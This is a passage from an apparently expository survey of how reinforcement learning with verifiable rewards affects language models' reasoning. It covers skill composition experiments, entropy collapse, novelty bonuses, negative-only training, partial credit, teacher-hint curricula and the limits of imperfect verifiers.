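| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) = X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) = X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X = X | No | 0 of 11 |

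The first three shortcuts all remove a part of the circuit that is always true or always false. The fourth, which the model never used, works differently. It is a standard law of logic that Qwen3 has very probably read in ordinary notation. If GRPO had only helped the model recognise familiar laws behind the disguised gates, one might expect the model to use this law too. The model seems to have learned one kind of simplification and extended it to a closely related one.

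In this experiment, training expanded the model's stock of procedures, but not necessarily the set of circuits it could simplify. With a higher token limit, the starting model could probably have solved many of the longer circuits one gate at a time, since it solved nearly all of those whose solutions fit within the limit. The tight limit made shortcuts necessary. When a model has thousands of tokens to spare, a slow solution can earn the same reward as a quick one, so there is less pressure to find shortcuts.

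### Chaining invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one after the other. (They are a different team from the Yuan and colleagues who studied rejection fine-tuning on GSM8K.) They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function removes vowels and another reverses the string, applying them in that order turns "planet" into "plnt" and then "tnlp".

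Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. It answered questions with the function's definition in the prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct answers, with the definition removed. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. It was trained on combinations of some functions and tested on combinations of the others.

Policy-gradient training on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. With repeated rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems, accuracy on three-function problems never rose above 2.6%. On five-function problems, the policy-gradient model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem to about 25 with 1,024. But on problems with one or two functions, which the starting model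 could often solve, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues found on benchmarks.

Practice on single functions brought accuracy on those functions to around 90% but left accuracy near zero on problems that combined three or more. Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the mistakes on three-function problems. Before training on combinations, the model's most common mistake was to ignore the combination, for instance by working out only one function. After policy-gradient training on pairs of functions, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in working out a single function.

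Chaining also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used. A model that already had basic Countdown skills improved from 17% to 35% on three-number puzzles after training on combinations of string functions. A model without those skills failed completely.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, reached a different conclusion about single-step practice. They invented disguised versions of four algebraic systems. In one, combining two groups of letters means adding the alphabet positions of corresponding letters, counting from A = 0 and wrapping around after Z, so A,C,Z and B,B,C give B,D,B. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems requiring two to five in a row. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least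 12.5% after training, and their average success rate was about 60%.

They explain this by multiplying the accuracies of the individual steps, as in the earlier four-step calculation. Raising the accuracy of each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing five steps from 0.24% to 17%. The product of the step accuracies correlated well with accuracy on whole problems (0.69 to 0.96). GRPO also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

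Wang and colleagues infer too much when they treat 128 failed attempts as a sign that the base model lacked the capability. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 73% chance of failing all 128, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Some of the capabilities they call new would therefore count as sharpening if the base model were given as many attempts as Abdulsalam and colleagues allowed.

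The results on single-step practice may disagree because the models started with different abilities. A chain of operations in Wang and colleagues' systems looks like ordinary addition, which a pretrained model can already work through from left to right. Yuan and colleagues' model had just trained on about 116,000 answers to single-function problems and tended to stop after one function. Making each step more reliable may be enough for a model that already chains steps. Otherwise, training has to reward chaining, which requires the model to chain steps successfully at least occasionally.

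### When complete solutions never appear

Qu distinguishes three situations before reinforcement learning begins. In the amplification regime, the model has the necessary skills and already produces complete solutions often enough to find them by sampling. In the composition-limited regime, it has the skills but rarely or never puts them together. In the acquisition-limited regime, it lacks at least one of the skills as well. (If a model solves problems while failing tests of the supposedly necessary skills, Qu suspects the tests.)

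To compare these regimes, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The models learned both operations almost perfectly, but those given no examples that mixed the two solved none of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts per problem. Qu also gave copies of the models 100 or 300 mixed examples, then ran the same GRPO procedure on every version.

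| Model | Mixed examples before GRPO | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

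With no mixed examples, GRPO did not improve Qwen3 or a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Gemma initially did just as badly on the test problems but improved a great deal. Qu found that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could mean a success rate as low as one in 21,000. The test results had not revealed these rare successes, but rewarding a few of them seems to have been enough to start the improvement.

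Models' individual skills poorly predicted the effect of GRPO. Some models were trained on 300 mixed examples but never on the second operation alone. Before GRPO, they could hardly ever perform that operation when prompted for it alone, yet GRPO raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu concedes that measuring separate skills does not yet predict the effect of training any better than counting complete solutions does.

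*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar threshold in problems that chain several calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a lot if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts, but had no effect otherwise, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-function problems, where an occasional success is more likely than on chains of three or more.

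*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how far training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model. The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems about places such as zoos and schools. The base model was trained on problems that need two to ten arithmetic operations. Within 128 attempts, it could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which excluded correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

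GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were not in the GRPO training data. Training on easier problems thus expanded the model's abilities to harder ones, as the four-step calculation predicts. On problems with two to ten operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. The gains faded when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond the base model's abilities.

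Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of the base model's pretraining data that used one of the settings. When the share was zero or 0.1%, GRPO could not transfer skills to that setting from another. When it was 1%, all of it two-operation problems, the trained model could solve even 20-operation problems in that setting. Many of its correct solutions to the longer problems had structures unlike those it had seen in the familiar setting.

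Supervised training on problems of the right difficulty can prepare a model for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between the two methods. On the hardest problems, a combination beat GRPO alone by 10.8%, and using most of the computation for GRPO worked best. On problems just beyond the base model's range, mostly supervised training with a little GRPO did better.

### Finding the right combination

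Yuan and colleagues' questions specify which functions to apply and in what order. Someone working on an open problem has to find the combination, which is usually the hard part.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this with Countdown puzzles. They sorted solutions by pattern, so that 9 ÷ 3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They removed this pattern and every four-number pattern that extends it from the training puzzles, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the rest with GRPO. The model still learned to use the removed patterns, first the three-number pattern and then the four-number ones.

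Qwen2.5's pretraining data surely included such expressions, so Park and colleagues tested the model before training it further. It could write all the missing patterns, but very rarely did so for puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. So the patterns were not new to the model. The further training taught it when to use them, without rewarding it for using them.

Some patterns remained hard after training. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 can make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes from left to right must write "8 ÷" before it has worked out that the bracket should equal one third. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's four-number solutions were correct 61% of the time when they divided one number by an expression of the other three, compared with 88% when they divided one pair by the other. This resembles Zhou and Li's finding that training narrows a model's choices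 mostly at the start of a solution.

Search becomes much harder with more functions to choose from. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), a workshop poster at ICML, uses a programming language with 119 basic functions for transforming coloured grids. The model sees examples of grids before and after a transformation and has to write a program that performs the transformation. The functions form about 14,000 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples, although many of them don't fit together.

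Models that had learned only single-function programs solved no two-function tasks after GRPO. Examples of two-function programs helped, provided that no single function could do the same job. For example, mirroring a grid both horizontally and vertically doesn't qualify, because it is the same as rotating the grid 180 degrees. An 8-billion-parameter model that learned from suitable examples solved 18.3% of two-function tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 0.6% for one that learned from programs a single function could replace. GRPO then added about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. Success on three- and four-function tasks did not improve.

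Ma and Anand conclude that reinforcement learning improves a model's existing ability to compose functions but can't extend it to longer chains. That conclusion is too broad, because Yuan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues reported gains on longer chains. But when the question doesn't indicate which functions to use, each extra step multiplies the number of possible chains, and making the individual steps more reliable does little to narrow them down.

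### Whether a combination counts as new

Recombining existing parts can produce something new, though not every unseen combination should count. A sceptic could say that all these models only rearranged what they already had, since the contraction of bae to a, for example, contains no information beyond the two rules behind it. But that standard would also exclude every theorem, because theorems follow from accepted axioms, and every computer program, because programs combine a small set of instructions. Counting every unseen combination as new is too loose a standard, because it would include the answer to a cookie problem with different numbers.

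It makes more sense to ask how hard the combination was to find and whether the model can reuse it. Yuan and colleagues' model did not have to find the combination, because the question spelled it out, so the result is hardly a discovery. But the model did learn a procedure that was new to it. It acquired a general ability to chain functions, which it had almost entirely lacked, and used it on functions outside the second stage of training and on another task.

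The rewrite grammar comes closer to discovery. Nobody told the model which steps to merge, and it kept and reused the mergers that worked. But the mergers were short enough that a program could easily list them all. If a solver has 100 possible moves at each point, there are a million three-step sequences and 10^40 twenty-step ones. Finding a useful twenty-step sequence would be an achievement even if every move were familiar.

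### From invented tasks to ordinary mathematics

Researchers design these tasks so that the base model lacks a particular combination. Pretraining on much of the internet already covers many combinations in school mathematics, which leaves less room for later training to expand the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the results of Yue and colleagues with those of ProRL. The explanation fits both sets of results, but it is hard to check without knowing which tasks were in the models' pretraining data.

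Experiments with more ordinary mathematics have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and tested them on problems that required two of those skills together. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed to combine them. On problems that called for a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed to combine skills because nothing in the training rewarded doing so. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their view. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

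*Composition-RL* (2026) rewarded combination directly by joining pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs were more accurate on chains of three problems, which did not appear in training, than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy was 69% rather than 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% rather than 58% for a 30-billion-parameter model. This resembles Yuan and colleagues' result, at a larger scale and with real mathematics. But the figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the untrained models would have matched the trained ones if given a thousand attempts. The joined problems also specify which results to pass on, as Yuan and colleagues' questions do.

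Real research problems have no agreed list of component skills, and some may need a concept that is absent from the model's training data. The closest case in these experiments is Qu's three models that learned only one of the two operations, all of which still scored zero after GRPO.

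## Experiments that direct the search for candidates

Researchers have tried to prevent failures like those of Qu's three models by changing which candidates a model generates or how it learns from them. Many of these methods use information from outside the model and its verifier, such as a teacher's worked solution, so selection may be only part of the reason when one of them succeeds.

### Novelty search and deceptive goals

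The idea of steering a search towards the unfamiliar is older than language models. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness To Solve Problems Through The Search For Novelty*, introduced a form of artificial evolution that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how close they come to the goal. They did this because a score for progress can be deceptive, meaning that it rewards steps that lead to a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of someone whose fingers are stuck in a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them. The person has to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards.

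Their best-known experiment evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. The conventional search favoured networks whose robots finished close to the goal. But the maze had a dead end just below the goal, so robots that drove into it scored well and their descendants tended to stay there. Novelty search instead rewarded robots for reaching places that earlier robots had not. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining the two approaches, defines a robot's novelty score as the average distance from its behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in an archive. Novelty search reached the goal after significantly fewer trials than the conventional search, even though it used the goal only to decide when to stop. It also evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those from the conventional search.

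Novelty search still depends on what its designers choose to compare. Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' behaviour rather than the networks that drove them. Many networks drive a robot to the same place, so a search that rewards new places soon runs out of easy ones and has to explore the rest of the maze. Text has no such small set of behaviours. Nearly every unfamiliar string of tokens is nonsense, so a language model rewarded for novelty alone could produce new nonsense indefinitely. Methods for language models therefore combine novelty with a check by a verifier.

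A verifier that checks only the final answer gives no reward for a near miss, so it can't steer a model towards one. It can still steer training in the wrong direction across many problems, as in Liu's example, where rewarding strategy A made strategy B rarer.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is only 0.08 nats. RLVR often drives entropy very low, which *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls entropy collapse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to training on accuracy alone, which reduces exploration and can leave a model stuck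 with a mediocre method. Once the answers in a group are nearly identical, they tend to all succeed or all fail, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

Whether an update lowers entropy depends on which tokens it rewards. Suppose a model begins a solution with a familiar method 80% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. Raising the familiar method to 90% lowers entropy to 0.33, while raising the rare method to 30% increases it to 0.61. Entropy therefore collapses when high advantages go mostly to tokens that were already likely. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Cui and colleagues (2025) used the covariance between a token's advantage and its probability to control entropy during training. A fixed entropy term in the training objective had not been enough to prevent collapse.

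*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature only postpones the collapse in entropy. It also argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change rests on an unreasonable assumption, and that their method can hold back tokens useful for exploration.

More entropy is not always better. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 3 random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts. Its entropy rose, but its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed. Variety among good answers helps, but entropy measures variety among good and bad answers alike.

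### Bonuses for unfamiliar correct answers

ExTra, a method from Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, rewards a correct answer for being unlike earlier answers to the same problem. A separate small model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The training algorithm then calculates

novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier answer

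and adds a multiple of this to the answer's GRPO advantage. Wrong answers get no bonus, however unusual they are.

Suppose all six answers to the cookie problem are correct, so GRPO alone gives each an advantage of zero. Five calculate the total first and have a similarity of 0.95 to earlier answers, so their novelty is 0.05. The sixth gives one batch to each group of four people and has a similarity of 0.6, so its novelty is 0.4 and the update favours it.

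The bonus has no effect on problems where every answer is wrong. For these, ExTra saves the beginning of a failed answer and has the model continue from it in a later batch. It chooses the beginning that the model wrote with the lowest average entropy, on the theory that confident reasoning is more likely to be sound. In a test on 600 partial solutions, average entropy was the best of more than 20 predictors of later success, but the correlation was only −0.23.

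Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and averaged its results over six benchmarks. GRPO reached a pass@1 of 47.1% and a pass@16 of 66.4%, while ExTra, which combines a novelty bonus with restarts from saved beginnings, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone raised pass@16 by 4.2 points. Restarts alone lowered it by 1.2 points, which suggests that they help only when there is some variety to choose from. On a second model, the full method improved pass@16 by 2.6 points. This comparison shows that ExTra narrows the model's range of solutions less than GRPO does, but not that it expands the range beyond the base model's, because it is made against GRPO at 16 attempts, where trained models often still outperform their base models.

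Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured pass@k at up to 256 attempts and included the base model. Their bonus needs no separate embedding model. They average the language model's own internal activations over an answer to get a vector h, and calculate

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h′h′ᵀ over the comparison answers

The bonus is smaller when more of the comparison answers have vectors that point in the same direction as h. With λ = 1 and nine comparison vectors of length 1 along one axis, another vector of length 1 has a bonus of 0.1 if it lies along that axis and 1 if it is at right angles to it. In training, the reward includes a multiple of the bonus, and the comparison covers the whole group of answers.

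Tuyls and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an exploration bonus. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems with 80 attempts at each as a GRPO-trained version did with 256. When given many attempts, models trained with ordinary RLVR solved fewer problems than the base model, and the bonus removed that deficit. Tuyls and colleagues see this as a path towards discovering new behaviour, but much of the gain comes from keeping solutions that GRPO would have lost.

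They also tested the bonus without any training. They drew a large pool of answers from a fixed model, then used the bonus to choose a varied subset for the verifier. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this improved the verifier's efficiency by more than 50% on almost every task, though it sometimes made results worse with weaker models. The bonus reduced the number of verdicts needed, as SpannerSampling does in theory, but every solution was already in the pool.

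In both methods, the added information is a pretrained network's judgement of which answers resemble each other. This judgement contains no solution to the problem. The verifier still determines which answers are correct, so selection accounts for a large share of the results.

### Learning only from rejected answers

The judge's verdicts alone may be enough to preserve variety if training uses them differently. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, began from the problem that a program that fails a unit test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may have a bug the tests don't cover. Among programs that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, and 65% were wrong on TACO, another set. GRPO rewards those programs as if they were correct.

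The NOPO method only makes rejected answers less likely and never rewards an accepted answer directly. The pressure on a rejected answer fades once the model is less likely to write it than the starting model was. NOPO also multiplies each update by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the update has a quarter of its full weight. If none pass, it has no weight, so NOPO can't help with problems on which every answer fails.

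Suppressing wrong answers might preserve rare solutions. Suppose a model writes a familiar correct answer 30% of the time, a rare correct one 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If training halves the probability of wrong answers and divides the removed probability between the correct answers in proportion to their original probabilities, they rise to 63% and 2.1%. The rare answer becomes about twice as likely even if the model never sampled it during training. GRPO would mostly have reinforced the familiar one. Real networks may not redistribute probability in proportion, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rejected answers provide no information about where it should go.

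One experiment tested a 4-billion-parameter model on CodeContests with up to 512 attempts per problem. The second-to-last row of the table shows a rival method that also gives accepted answers a small positive weight.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.0% | 41.2% | 49.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 48.5% |
| Mostly negative | 22.4% | 47.6% | 59.6% | 63.6% |
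| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 61.0% | 67.0% |

GRPO reproduces the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, with a large gain when the model gets one attempt and a small loss when it gets many. NOPO did almost the opposite on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, where it raised pass@512 from 42.3% to 50.9% and slightly lowered pass@1. A model trained with NOPO on CodeContests also solved 32% of problems within 16 attempts on CodeForces, a set it had not trained on, compared with 23% for the base model.

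This is some of the better evidence that a judge alone can expand effective support, because NOPO had no teacher and used the same verdicts as GRPO. The base model gained less than one point between 256 and 512 attempts, so doubling its attempts again would probably not close a 16-point gap. Part of the gain might still come from removing trivial failures, such as unfinished programs, as in the early gains on Countdown. Comparing how the base model and the NOPO model failed on the newly solved problems would help show whether it does.

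The method also needs a judge that catches most mistakes. On olympiad mathematics, the language model itself was the judge and flagged only about one in ten wrong answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, NOPO did slightly worse than GRPO on these problems.

### Credit for partial progress

Neither NOPO nor a novelty bonus for correct answers can use a group in which nothing passes. One solution is to reward partial progress, which Clay and colleagues did for a single AIME problem. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

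The ordinary verifier gave a score of 1 for the answer 117 and 0 for any other answer. The alternative gave partial credit for five milestones that the researchers had taken from the solution.

| Milestone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Starts a correct approach, such as factoring | 0.05 |
| Finds how x and y are related | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Counts the pairs for at least one case | 0.15 |
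| Subtracts the duplicate (0, 0) | 0.25 |

A 32-billion-parameter language model checked each answer for the milestones. The answer 118, which doesn't account for the duplicate, earned 0.6, and answers that repeated themselves without making progress were penalized. Under GRPO's formula, if one answer in a group of eight earns only 0.05 and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer.

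Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training with the ordinary verifier raised this to 10.2%, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. Some of the new solutions combined steps differently from the worked solution the researchers had used to train other copies of the model.

In Clay and colleagues' experiment, such rewards sharpened behaviour the base model already had. The base model succeeded 3.9% of the time, which gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that such rewards can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model. When they used training to suppress the correct answer until the model never gave it, partial credit failed to bring the answer back. That model's average reward still climbed to about 0.6, which is also the reward for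 answering 118. Partial credit may have led it into a dead end, like the robots below the goal.

Clay and colleagues found the same limit in a simpler task, in which they trained models to produce a particular film quotation. They gave more partial credit to outputs that needed fewer letters changed to match the quotation. Training with partial credit raised one model's success rate from 0.5% to 49%, while rewarding only the exact quotation raised it to 10%. A larger model that had not produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training never produced it after training with either reward.

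The designers of these experiments supply a lot of information to the search. The quotation task compares each output with the answer itself, and the milestones outline a known solution. Progress on the AIME problem stalled without those intermediate rewards, so Deutsch's doubt about where the knowledge comes from applies strongly. To write such milestones for an open problem, someone would already have to know or guess how the proof should go.

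### Curricula and hints from a teacher

A stronger model can supply the missing steps instead. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found 147 competition problems, out of 2,000, that a 1.7-billion-parameter model could not solve in 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on the whole set helped with some of them, but at the end of training the model still failed on more than three-quarters of the 147 when given eight attempts at each. Zhu and Han then had DeepSeek-V3.2 write step-by-step solutions and showed the smaller model the first part of each.

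| Share of the teacher's steps shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 before training | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

The first quarter of a solution mattered more than any later quarter. That fits Zhou and Li's finding that models can often complete solutions they no longer start on their own.

Zhu and Han used the hints as a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks ordered by difficulty. Each problem has a limit on how many steps of the solution the model may see, and at first the limit is the whole solution. Each time the problem comes up, the algorithm picks a random number of steps to show, from zero up to the limit. If at least half of the model's eight answers are correct, that number becomes the new limit, which never rises. For a ten-step solution, the chance of seeing no hint starts at 1 in 11. If the model succeeds with four steps, the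 chance becomes 1 in 5.

Zhu and Han trained a model with the curriculum on 128 of these problems and compared it with one trained with GRPO on all 2,000. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 36.8% before training, 44.3% with GRPO and 47.3% with the curriculum. On 22 other problems that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.6% to 23.9% with GRPO and 31.8% with the curriculum. They also report that pass@k on AIME improved at every k up to 256.

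They describe this as a sixteenfold gain in data efficiency, but that figure includes only the training problems. Finding the unsolved ones took 128,000 sampled answers, and the GRPO run had no teacher. Two other curricula that used the same teacher's solutions reached 45.2% and 45.8%. The method of withdrawing hints therefore seems to account for one or two percentage points, and having hints at all may account for much of the rest.

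In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher more sparingly. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve and problems it could not solve at all. They picked ten of each kind, trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on a wider set that included hard problems. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

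These gains count as expansion at 256 attempts, although some AIME answers at that budget will be lucky guesses. They do not show that selection produced the new solutions, because the teacher supplied the steps that the students had failed to find. Selection helped the students learn to solve problems without being given those steps. Zhu and Han had to discard 11 of their 147 problems because the teacher failed on them too. If no available model or person could solve a problem, there would be no source of hints for it.

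### Research proposals written with less information

These remedies all give training more guidance or use its evaluations differently. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026; not the team behind NOPO) tried giving the generator less guidance. Following Campbell, they suspected that a model told everything about a scientific task would fall back on the usual approaches.

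The 12 tasks included analysing gene activity, planning spacecraft trajectories and predicting brain activity. Claude Opus 5 summarised each task at several levels of detail. One of five other models read a summary, searched the literature and proposed an idea. It then received the full task description and wrote a program, which an automatic evaluator scored. The ideas were only partly blind, because the models still knew roughly what the task was and could draw on what they had learned in pretraining.

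Xu and colleagues scored the proposals with Simonton's formula for creativity. They judged an idea's originality by how rarely a model repeated it in 112 proposals, so an original idea was not necessarily new to science. They judged its usefulness by how well the program performed in tests and its predictability by another model's opinion. Giving the model less information about the task, with the same instructions, raised the average creativity of the top 1% of proposals from 0.46 to 0.53. Their usefulness rose from 0.52 to 0.57, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so that gain is less certain. In a blind comparison, researchers with doctoral-level expertise rated the successful proposals as less obvious than those from a method that asks for analogies (3.6 against 3.0 out of 5).

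The second half of the method selects which proposals go on to the resource-intensive tests. Xu and colleagues trained a language model on 40,733 proposals with known results, pairing proposals from the top 5% with proposals from the rest. They used the same training formula as InstructGPT's reward model, with test results in place of human preferences. On 5,783 other proposals for the same tasks, the model could discard half and keep 82% of the most useful 5%, compared with 50% if the discarding were random.

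Xu and colleagues added both halves to SimpleTES, a system that, like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, repeatedly proposes and tests programs. This improved the final scores on all five tasks they tried. One winning program ranked genes by how strongly their activity is organised in space, using a method that chemists developed to trace paths between molecular states. It scored 0.918, compared with 0.906 for SimpleTES alone and 0.853 for the best existing method.

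The combined system also needed fewer tests during the search to match SimpleTES, but that count excludes the roughly 3,400 tested proposals per task that the selector had already learned from. That is more than twice as many proposals as a full run of SimpleTES generates. Limiting information did not depend on this earlier testing, and it improved the final score on the two tasks where Xu and colleagues tried it alone.

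The proposing models did not change during these experiments. Each could already produce the kinds of ideas that won, but was less likely to do so when its prompt included more information about the task. A model's effective support therefore depends on its prompt as well as its weights.

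## Experiments with imperfect judges

The model that Xu, Zou and colleagues trained to screen research proposals discarded some of the most useful ones. Sampling more candidates can often make up for good ones that a judge rejects. Judges also accept bad candidates, which more sampling does not correct.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. Out of a million answers, it accepts 10,000 correct ones and 9,900 wrong ones, which is the same proportion. If p is the share of answers that are correct and f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, then

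share of accepted answers that are correct = p ÷ (p + f(1 − p))

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more only raises the chance that the judge accepts something. With a perfect judge, best-of-n would return a correct answer 63% of the time with 100 samples and almost always with 1,000. With this judge, picking at random among the accepted answers gives a correct one 44% of the time with 100 samples, and never much more than 50% of the time, however many samples are drawn.

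The problem gets worse as correct answers get rarer. If only one answer in 10,000 is correct, the same judge accepts about 100 wrong answers for every correct one. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, it could accept only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers. A judge that works well on ordinary problems may therefore be useless for finding solutions at the edge of a model's effective support.

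Running the same checker twice doesn't help, because a fixed rule makes the same mistakes each time. In the first example, a second checker that also accepted 1% of wrong answers, but made its mistakes independently of the first, would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 99%. In practice, two sets of tests for the same problem may well miss the same cases.

Training against such a judge has the same weakness. In the idealised theory of penalised training, the probabilities of all accepted answers rise by the same factor, so a model could learn to pass the check almost every time and still be wrong half the time.

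Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often incorrect programs pass unit tests. They used HumanEval, a set of programming problems by Chen and colleagues, and a similar set called MBPP. The original tests were the judge, and extended versions with many more tests determined which programs were correct. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

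Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when weaker models wrote them. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of sampling would have let those models catch up. Stroebl and colleagues suspect this is because weaker models understand the tasks less well. The formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption, since a lower p means more of the accepted answers are wrong. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have removed much of it.

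The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent, because the tasks differed in difficulty. In a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, about 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, but only 37% of those accepted on the fifth are, because by then almost all the tasks without an accepted program are hard.

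If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, this simplified model implies that a developer should give up after two attempts. In experiments with four Llama and Code Llama models, where a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer. These limits apply to imperfect tests. A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof has f = 0, so the developer can keep sampling for as long as the budget allows.

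### The peak in true quality

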